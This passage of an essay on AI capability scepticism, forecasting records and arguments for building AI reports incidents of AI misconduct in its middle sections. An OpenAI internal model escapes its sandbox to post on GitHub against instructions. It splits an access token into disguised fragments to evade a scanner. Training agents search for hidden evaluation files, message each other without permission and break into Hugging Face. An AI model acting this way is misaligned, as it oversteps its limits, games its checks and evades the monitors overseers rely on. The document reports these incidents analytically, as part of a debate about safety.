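The assumption of a constant error rate is wrong because most tokens are easy. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) uses one error rate for the small number of "key" tokens that hold a long text together, and a much lower rate for the rest. Suppose 50 tokens in 1,000 are key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the others have a rate of 0.001%. The chance of a correct answer is then about 60%, compared with 0.004% if every token had an error rate of 1%. The chance still falls as the number of key tokens grows.

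LeCun's formula assumes that errors are permanent, and dropping that assumption changes the result. A mathematician who writes a wrong line, notices it and crosses it out has failed by the formula, even if the finished proof is perfect. If a system goes off track with probability 1% at each step and, when off track, gets back on with probability 20% at each step, then in the long run it is on track 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%, of the time. This is true whether the task has a thousand steps or a million.

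Systems can recover from errors when a model rereads its own working, a programmer's tests reject faulty code, or a proof checker refuses an invalid step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes more than a million moves. The researchers split the task into single moves and gave each to a fresh copy of the model, which saw only what it needed for that move. They sampled answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other, and threw out badly formatted answers because these tended to be wrong in other ways too.

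If the model is right with probability *p* and there is one rival answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

*1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)*

At *p* = 99% and a lead of four votes, the error rate per move drops from one in 100 to about one in 100 million. By the formula, this requires only about four times as many calls to the model.

| Steps | Chance of no errors, without correction | Chance of no errors, with a four-vote lead |
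|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | effectively zero | 99% |

Meyerson and colleagues' system finished the million-move puzzle without a single mistake, and they found that relatively small models were good enough.

But voting helps only if the right answer is the model's most likely answer at each step, since copies that share a misconception will vote for it together. Someone also has to divide the task into steps, which is easy for a puzzle but hard for a job like running a hospital. Where nobody can check the intermediate steps, LeCun's formula is still a useful warning. Meyerson and colleagues themselves note that language models' performance declines as tasks get longer, often exponentially.

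The argument correctly describes a weakness of uncorrected output, but it does not prove that language models are doomed. LeCun repeated it in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023) reports that in May 2023 he predicted such models would have a very short shelf life of about five years, a forecast that runs until 2028.

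By April 2026 LeCun was relying more on a different argument, which doesn't need the formula. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that current systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He thinks they lack a world model, which is a way to predict the state of the world after a given action. A machine that had one could plan by comparing the consequences of different actions, and he thinks it would have to learn from video and other sensory data as well as text. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build such machines, so he now has a commercial stake in this argument.

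This argument is stronger for robots than for work done on a computer, where AI has made most of its progress. It also leaves some cause for concern, because LeCun said that producing actions without being able to predict their results "might be dangerous", and companies are already selling agents that he thinks do this.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple published what looked like experimental proof of a limit. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. They worried that models might have seen the answers to standard mathematics tests during training. They therefore used four puzzles that they could make harder one piece at a time, with a simulator to check every move:

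- the Tower of Hanoi;
- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers swap sides along a line;
- River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left with whom;
- Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

On easy puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models and used less computation. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on hard ones. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight or more disks, the solutions that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried in its working were almost never right.

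As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the models failed, the models began to write less reasoning, though they had plenty of room left. Even when the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow instructions, it failed at about the same point. Claude's performance also varied widely between puzzles. It could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but it went wrong by about the fourth move in River Crossing and could not solve a version that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had probably seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles on the web.

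Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credited an AI model, Claude Opus, with most of the writing. The rebuttal's strongest point was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, so the Apple team had marked models down for failing to solve impossible puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication, confirmed that some of the puzzles were unsolvable. The mistake was embarrassing, but it doesn't explain why Claude failed with only three pairs.

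Lawsen also argued, less successfully, that the models had run out of room to write. By Lawsen's own corrected arithmetic, the 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 disks, and most models collapsed before nine. Lawsen then argued that the models were choosing to stop early, and quoted a statement from one that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. But *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports experiments in which models had a budget of 30,000 tokens, never hit it, and still had trouble with the puzzle.

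In the most useful test, Lawsen asked models for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves. Several models answered correctly nearly every time, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The models could evidently produce the method but couldn't write out thousands of moves without a mistake.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this reading. The experimenters gave models an explicit rule for a ten-disk puzzle, shuffled the disks' labels so that memorised solutions would not help, and asked for increasingly long sequences of opening moves. Accuracy fell as expected if small random errors were accumulating, with no sign of a sudden breakdown in reasoning. This is the compounding error LeCun described, occurring in long answers that nobody checks. Meyerson and colleagues showed that checking eliminates it on the same puzzle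 with twenty disks.

The Apple paper therefore found a real weakness but overstated what it meant. Shojaee and colleagues wrote of possible "fundamental barriers", though they acknowledged that their puzzles covered only a narrow slice of reasoning. It is still odd that instructions didn't help, and that matters to anyone who wants to know how models think. But in judging capability, it matters more whether a system can do the job with the tools it has, and it can solve the puzzle if it can write a program to do so.

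### Will more of the same reach AGI?

Many researchers think language models will keep improving but larger versions of them will never be AGI. In March 2025 the AAAI published a study of the field by 24 senior researchers, including Stuart Russell, Oren Etzioni and Tom Dietterich, along with a survey of 475 people. In the survey, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This became one of the most quoted statistics in the debate.

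The 76% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. According to AAAI (2025), two-thirds of the respondents were academics and about a fifth were students. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on, with just over 55% answering those on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI. The 76% may therefore describe only those who chose the AGI questions, and people with strong opinions about AGI were probably more likely to do so.

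The question also concerned only one route to AGI, not whether or when AGI will come. Many respondents thought this route needed an addition like the one Marcus wanted. Of those who answered, 61.8% thought symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons at a human level. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists other gaps the study identified in current systems, which were poor at long-term planning, could not keep learning after training, and had nothing like a person's memory of past events.

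The survey's policy answers are only partly consistent with a lack of worry. The Decoder reports that 70% of respondents opposed halting research until safety mechanisms were in place, which makes sense if AGI is far off. But 82% thought that AGI developed by private companies should be under public control.

Nobody can yet say whether the 76% were right, and it may never be possible, because "current approaches" has no fixed meaning. When the respondents answered, reasoning models were only months old and few people used agents. If the systems of late 2026 count as scaled-up versions of the same approach, the majority's doubts look weaker than they did. If they count as a new approach, the majority could be right about the old one and still be surprised by how quickly companies found a better one.

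### Forecasts against events

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a cleaner test, because it asked people for probabilities with dates. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, the gold-medal standard. Across four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters, who tend to give the lowest estimates of AI risk, were further off.

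Forecasters repeatedly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI appears to have done so in under two years. By October 2026 it had also solved hundreds of other open problems and scored 94% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems with known answers. Even Todd, who argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027.

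Software shows a similar pattern. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures how long a software task can be, in hours of a skilled person's work, for a model to complete it 80% of the time. The best measured figure was an hour and a half on 20 April 2026. By 8 May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had raised it to three hours and six minutes. Later in the year, METR examined Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

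People have also expected too much of AI. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous catalogue, includes Minsky's 1970 forecast of a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years and the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast of humanlike computers by around 2010. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists four misses and one hit, the olympiad gold medal, among the five recent predictions it has settled.

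*AI 2027* (2025), a much-discussed scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, describes AI automating its own development and becoming superintelligent in 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, but thought it would more likely than not happen later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%.

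| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022: 2.3% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Too slow |
| AI researchers, 2024: a famous open maths problem falls in about 2054 | Apparent solution in September 2026 | Too slow |
| Todd, 2025: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| Todd, 2025: 23% on a hard programming test by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | Too slow |
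| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too slow |
| Geoffrey Hinton: radiologists obsolete by 2021 | They were not | Too fast |
| Elon Musk: AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | It was not | Too fast |
| Dario Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | It did not | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*: pace of progress in 2025 | About 65–75% of the forecast pace | Too fast |

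Counting the rows is a poor way to judge which side predicted better. AI Forecast Ledger picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be extreme, and Todd has an interest in showing that people like himself were too cautious. Four of the five "too slow" errors concern mathematics and programming, so they are not independent. But they come from panels of forecasters and more than a thousand researchers, while the "too fast" errors come mostly from famous individuals.

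The errors also differ in size. If the Navier–Stokes solution is correct, the 2024 survey's forecast was off by nearly 30 years. Todd reckons that when a company leader promised something in six months, people who assumed it would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. That rule would not have corrected Hinton's forecast about radiologists, which depended on hospitals as well as software.

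### Timelines shorten in 2026

By spring 2026 many forecasters were revising their views, though mostly by modest amounts. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's eighth survey, held from 20 April to 11 May. In mid-2025, panellists had first rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity.

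Among people who answered both times, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. Most participants (74%) stayed within a point of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised theirs by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

The panel also forecast AGI, which the institute defined strictly as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this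 century moves the experts' even-odds date some years past 2050.

Even the panel's short-range forecasts quickly went out of date. Experts expected METR's 80% measure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. The Mythos result of just over three hours came out before the survey closed.

The sharpest revision came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed since. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as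 the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main evidence was METR's estimate of progress inside Anthropic. They took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even in their most aggressive August forecast, the chance of this was less than 4%. Several simple extrapolations then gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

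This is a large change to rest mainly on one estimate of one company, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned that their modelling might contain errors, and could not say with confidence why their earlier model had been wrong. Sceptics may fairly ask why anyone should trust the group in November when events since August had surprised it so much. But progress had been faster than the group expected, even though its members were already among the most aggressive forecasters in the world.

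Others moved in the same direction. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who is very worried about AI, reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting, but also that many of those revising their forecasts should have done so months earlier, because the companies had already been describing the acceleration.

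Different definitions explain little of the gap between 2050 and 2027, since outperforming top experts is at least as demanding as outperforming most professionals. The panel answered six months earlier, before METR's report, and it includes many people who have never found talk of an intelligence explosion persuasive. The panel's next forecasts will show how much the evidence from late 2026 changed its members' views.

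### The scepticism that survives

The sceptics' economic predictions have held up best. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment, as most forecasters expected. At the end of 2025 people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks, more than the 4% most of the panel had forecast but still a small share. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that inventions take decades to spread through an economy, and nothing so far refutes them. Slow adoption is less reassuring about AI that does AI research, because a company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for customers or regulators.

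Unreliable answers are another good reason for doubt. According to AAAI's study, unreliability was the largest topic in AI research, and most scientists were pessimistic about solving it soon. The most spectacular results of 2026 came in mathematics and programming, where a machine can test an answer and try again. Legal opinions and medical diagnoses can't be tested this way, so a mistake may go unnoticed until it does harm. So it is reasonable to doubt that success in mathematics will carry over quickly to fields where checking is slow or expensive.

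AI's abilities are also still uneven, as they were when Claude could make a hundred moves in one puzzle and four in another. LeCun's point about the physical world is an example of this unevenness, and the failed forecast about radiologists shows how much of a job can remain after software has learned its most visible part. Unevenness makes it harder to predict when AI will match people at everything. It is less useful for judging when AI could do serious damage, because a system that is very good at breaking into computers could be dangerous even if it can't do physical tasks like loading a dishwasher.

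Capability scepticism therefore remains defensible mainly as a claim about how long the remaining gaps will take to close. The claims that language models can't reason or can't finish long tasks have fared much worse. In April 2026 LeCun put a timescale on his scepticism, saying that within five years, "at the very best", researchers might be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it.

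## Why do some researchers who expect powerful AI still want to build and release it?

People who expect very powerful AI have several separate arguments for building it, and a person can accept one while rejecting the rest. Some arguments imply that the danger is small or manageable. Others imply that stopping would be worse than continuing, and these appeal even to people who find the danger alarming.

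### Machines without drives

Jerry Kaplan earned one of the first doctorates in AI, in 1979, and now teaches at Stanford. In October 2026 he called the public debate about AI a "clown show". *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026) quotes him as saying it is "complete and absolute nonsense" to fear that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and wipe out humanity. He thinks people should worry about nearer dangers, such as cyberattacks.

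LeCun has argued for years that people crave dominance because they evolved as a social species, and that intelligence alone brings no such craving. Since machines did not evolve, he argues, they will have the goals their designers give them, and designers can also build in limits.

This argument is a good answer to people who expect a machine to become resentful, but a weaker one to Wiener, who warned about machines that do harm while pursuing the goals their makers gave them. Designers also choose a language model's goals less directly than the argument implies. They choose examples and rewards, and the model learns whatever behaviour scores well, as the coin-collecting agent did.

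A system that broke its designers' rules without anyone telling it to would count against the argument. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two such cases, both involving an internal model built to work alone for long periods. In one, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest rules required posting them on the public website GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off computer meant to block outside access, and then posted the results on GitHub.

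In the other case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt, so the model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them later. It wrote explicitly that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

Kaplan could reply that the model had no desires of its own. It was following one of two conflicting instructions in the first case and trying to finish its task in the second. That seems right, but it means a system can break out of its restrictions without having desires, so their absence is not much reassurance. Kaplan partly allows for this when he compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, and says that agents are different.

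The journalist Carl Franzen (2026) is unworried for nearly the opposite reason. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, he argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. If he is wrong, he expects people to fight back with other powerful AIs on their side. His main fear is that people will use AI to hurt and kill each other. That is hard to reconcile with his first claim, because people are intelligent and not all of them value human life.

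Other writers made related arguments that autumn. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) defends the claim in its title but accepts that AI still poses risks. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. The industry has spread the story, but Turing and Wiener were telling it decades before the industry existed.

### How much control does training give?

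In 2023 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published the essay "AI is easy to control". *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023) quotes their estimate that the risk of extinction from AI is about 1%, "a tail risk worth considering".

They argue that training gives developers a great deal of influence over how a model behaves. A model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program measures how far the model's output is from what the developers want, calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect that gap, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Developers can also put the model in the same situation thousands of times, or go back to an earlier version if they dislike the new one. Parents have less influence over their children, these researchers argue, and most children still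 grow up to be decent people.

Pope has also argued against a scenario called the "sharp left turn", in an essay that won a $50,000 first prize from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* describes the scenario as a sudden shift in which AI becomes far more capable across new areas while diverging from human values. People who fear it often point to human evolution, which took millions of years to produce apes and then very quickly produced a species that builds spacecraft and uses contraception. Pope replies that humans leapt ahead when they began passing knowledge down the generations, which evolution could not do through genes. AI training already keeps what a model learns, so he does not expect a similar leap.

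But developers can adjust every weight in a model without knowing what the weights do. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score, including cheating if that works. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during one training run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and that the training then reinforced this behaviour. The agents also increasingly sent each other messages without permission. OpenAI measured these trends only when it went back to investigate.

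OpenAI also has evidence that supports Belrose and Pope. Its long-running model was bad at remembering instructions during long jobs, so the company trained it to remember them, and it then stayed within bounds for longer. Training does seem to give developers a great deal of influence, as Belrose and Pope say, but developers don't always know what they are teaching. The strongest evidence against Belrose and Pope would be a dangerous habit that survived after developers had found it and trained hard against it, whereas OpenAI's cases mostly concern habits that it had not yet understood.

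Byrnes is much more pessimistic than Belrose and Pope, though he welcomed their essay as a serious contribution. The phrase "easy to control" in their title is a claim about what developers can do, not about whether all of them will make the effort.

### Does gradual release find faults in time?

If developers can't foresee every fault, one response is to release AI in small steps and learn from each. OpenAI calls this "iterative deployment" and defends it in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a March 2025 post. The company used to think of AGI as a sudden leap, which would mean preparing by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI says this is why it held back GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. In that case, developers can learn from each release how to make the next one safer, while society gets time to adapt and people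 enjoy the benefits.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in its post on safety and alignment. According to Fortune (2025), he thinks the post subtly tips OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He has a point about the history, since GPT-2's staged release already looked a lot like iterative deployment. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thought the post was strong given its assumptions, but he strongly disagreed with several of them.

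Gradual release works as a safety measure only if faults appear while the stakes are low, someone notices them and understands what they mean, and the damage is reversible.

OpenAI presents its handling of the long-running model as a success for the approach. The company's standard tests had missed the model's bad behaviour, but limited internal use revealed it before any public release. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of a model's actions, because each step can look harmless by itself. When the company replayed a small set of old sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

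The faults appeared early and staff noticed them, but some of the damage could not be undone. Although OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. A leaked trick for training small models hurts nobody, but a leaked method for making a pathogen would be just as hard to take back, as would a dangerous model that people had already downloaded.

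Developers may also fail to notice a problem in time. Before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, a team at OpenAI had seen some of the warning signs in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know what those signs meant. An alert exposed the agents on 19 July, a day before OpenAI published its account of the successful pause. OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that this had already happened, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). OpenAI was still able to pause some training for two weeks afterwards and keep its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

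The model mainly responsible for the break-in was for internal research only. Companies use their most capable models internally first, and gradual public release can't reveal faults in a model that the public never gets. If AI speeds up AI research, the gap between one public release and the next could also become large, which would make the lessons of the last release less useful. OpenAI says that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive". The events of 2026 support the modest claim that real use exposes faults that tests miss, but they are also evidence against relying on real use to expose those faults before they do harm.

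### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think society will have time to adapt to AI because institutions absorb inventions slowly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. In their view, AI may transform society, but over decades and under human control.

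Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from progress in applications and from adoption. The table below combines the obstacles they describe with an example from law given by the legal site Jotwell.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | A company trains a better language model | Limits on computing power and new ideas |
| Applications | Someone uses it to build a better legal research tool | Unreliability, and knowledge that nobody has written down |
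| Adoption | Law firms use the tool widely | Habits, regulation and the need to reorganise work |

An advance in methods can be sudden and still take years to have wide effects. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but the process took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. Electric power didn't noticeably raise measured productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

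Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow adoption to protect people from dangerous AI. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with a larger job. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can stop capable systems from gaining power. They would give each system only the access it needs, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety threshold.

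Like capability sceptics, they reject the idea of a rapid takeoff and doubt that AI will far outperform people who use AI. But they agree with deployment optimists that AI will become far more advanced than it is today, that controlling it is feasible, and that powerful models should not be kept in a few hands. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference, "We're not AI skeptics." Much of their argument is about whether and how people deploy capable AI, which is the less noticed half of the first factor in the formula for risk.

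AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals buying a system to predict sepsis, when the boldest will determine the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Counting hours of use can also mislead, because an official could take a major policy from a chatbot in a single session. The adopters that matter most in the group's scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are skilled at using AI and face few rules about using it in their own research.

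The two sides also disagree about how good AI can get. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because human performance is already close to the limit in both. The AI Futures Project sees no reason to think the limit is there. Someone writing in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, but superforecasters later did better, and teams of superforecasters did better still.

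In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before causing harm. The harm could even be worse if hospitals and power companies are slow to adopt AI for defence. Their answer to misuse is resilience, which includes finding and fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They think restricting models would delay attackers by only a few months, because freely downloadable models are not far behind the best ones.

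Narayanan and Kapoor have also shifted their position on recursive self-improvement, at least in emphasis. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they said their thesis held "even in the face of hypothetical developments such as self-improvement". In July 2026, Narayanan said it held "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for instance from self-improvement. In September, he wrote that the need for human involvement helps people stay in control, and that fully automated self-improvement could undermine this. He suggested regulating such self-improvement.

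That clearly states what would count against his view, and it had not happened by then. Narayanan doesn't expect a sudden change even if AI takes over every well-defined research task. He points out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers and are releasing software only moderately faster. But METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic suggests that slow change in the wider economy is a poor guide to what happens inside AI companies. "AI as normal technology" is therefore more convincing as a forecast of jobs and GDP than as a reason to be relaxed about AI research.

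### What does waiting cost?

Another argument for building AI quickly is that delay also harms people. OpenAI's post on safety says that almost any challenge facing humanity "feels surmountable" with a sufficiently capable AGI. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and that letting people die for lack of it was a form of murder.

The premise is reasonable, since about 60 million people die each year and better medicine would save some of them. It is harder to compare those lives with the risk of extinction. By Gowers's arithmetic, cutting that risk by 0.1 percentage points is equivalent to saving about eight million lives. On the very generous assumption that having advanced AI a year earlier would prevent a whole year's deaths, a year's delay would lead to 60 million more deaths. The delay would still be justified if it cut the risk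 of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If earlier AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold falls to 0.075 points.

This calculation counts only people alive today and treats a postponed death as a prevented one. It does show how disagreement about delaying AI can come from different estimates of the total risk. Someone who puts the risk at 1% will find it hard to believe that a single year of safety research could remove three-quarters of it, which is what would justify a year's delay. If they put the risk at 10%, removing less than a tenth of it would be enough.

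The argument is also hard to reconcile with "AI as normal technology". If hospitals will take decades to adopt existing AI, patients lose little when the next model arrives a year late. The argument would be weaker if the benefits depended more on adoption than on newer models. The small economic effects of AI so far suggest that they do, but this evidence is not decisive, because a future system that made medical discoveries by itself might help people sooner.

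*The death of humanity* (Messer, 2026) makes a more exuberant case for going ahead. Messer, who co-founded a technology company, expects "the most magical stretch of history" and mocks the people who predicted mass unemployment. By his figures, American unemployment was 4.3% in May 2026 and 4.5% in August, which is low by historical standards. These figures are good evidence against the claim that AI has already destroyed jobs on a large scale, but they show little so far of the benefits he expects and have almost no bearing on whether more powerful systems could escape control.

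### "The Chinese won't pause"

Some supporters of rapid development talk more about who will build advanced AI first than about its benefits. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also quotes him as saying that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead. Later that month President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) criticises the speech for its race rhetoric.

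Someone can accept this argument and still think AI is dangerous. Suppose an official believes the risk of catastrophe is 20% if her country keeps racing and stays ahead, 30% if it stops and a more careless rival takes the lead, and 5% if everybody stops. She would like everybody to stop. But if she is sure the rival won't, she should support building the technology, because a 20% risk of catastrophe is better than a 30% risk.

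Her decision depends on *q*, the chance that the rival would stop if her country did. Stopping is safer when

*5% × q + 30% × (1 − q) < 20%*

which is true when *q* is above 40%. Bessent in effect puts *q* at zero.

The most serious objection concerns the gap between 20% and 30%. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, it may be about as dangerous whoever builds it. If the two figures are equal, the threshold falls to zero, and any chance of a joint pause is a reason to stop. Defenders of the race can reply that a leading country could slow down at the end and use its lead to work on safety. That requires a long enough lead, and Kapoor and Narayanan think adversaries can match the best models within months. It also requires leaders who have spent years warning about falling behind to slow down voluntarily.

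Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that countries have much reason to race towards unsafe *use* of AI. They argue that accidents mostly harm the country where they happen, as with nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. In 2025 they found no sign that competition with China had stopped regulation, and noted that American state legislatures had considered 700 AI-related bills in 2024. But their analysis left out military AI, and Bessent's fear of China pulling ahead is presumably largely military.

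The clearest evidence against Bessent would be a slowdown that the United States and China both agreed to and kept. None happened in 2025–26, but nothing in that period showed that China would refuse one. Company leaders called for a collective slowdown in 2026, which shows that people can dislike a race and still take part in it.

Anthropic has long justified its work by arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, companies that care about safety should be among those at the frontier. Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, said in September 2026 that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. He also said he believed the company was trying its best. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October that everyone should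 expect rapid change, and he spoke mainly about how humanity could share the benefits. He published the speech in the newsletter *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), where he wrote that AI was in the early stages of the singularity and that he was trying to be clear about "my own culpability".

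## How worried are AI researchers, and how far can the surveys be trusted?

Company founders, prize-winners and well-known critics do most of the talking about AI risk. Several teams have surveyed the thousands of less famous researchers, and people often cite two of the results. In one survey, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction, or something about as bad, at 5%. In another, only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. The first result suggests a more worried field than the second, but the researchers were answering different questions, so both results can be right.

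### A 5% chance of the worst

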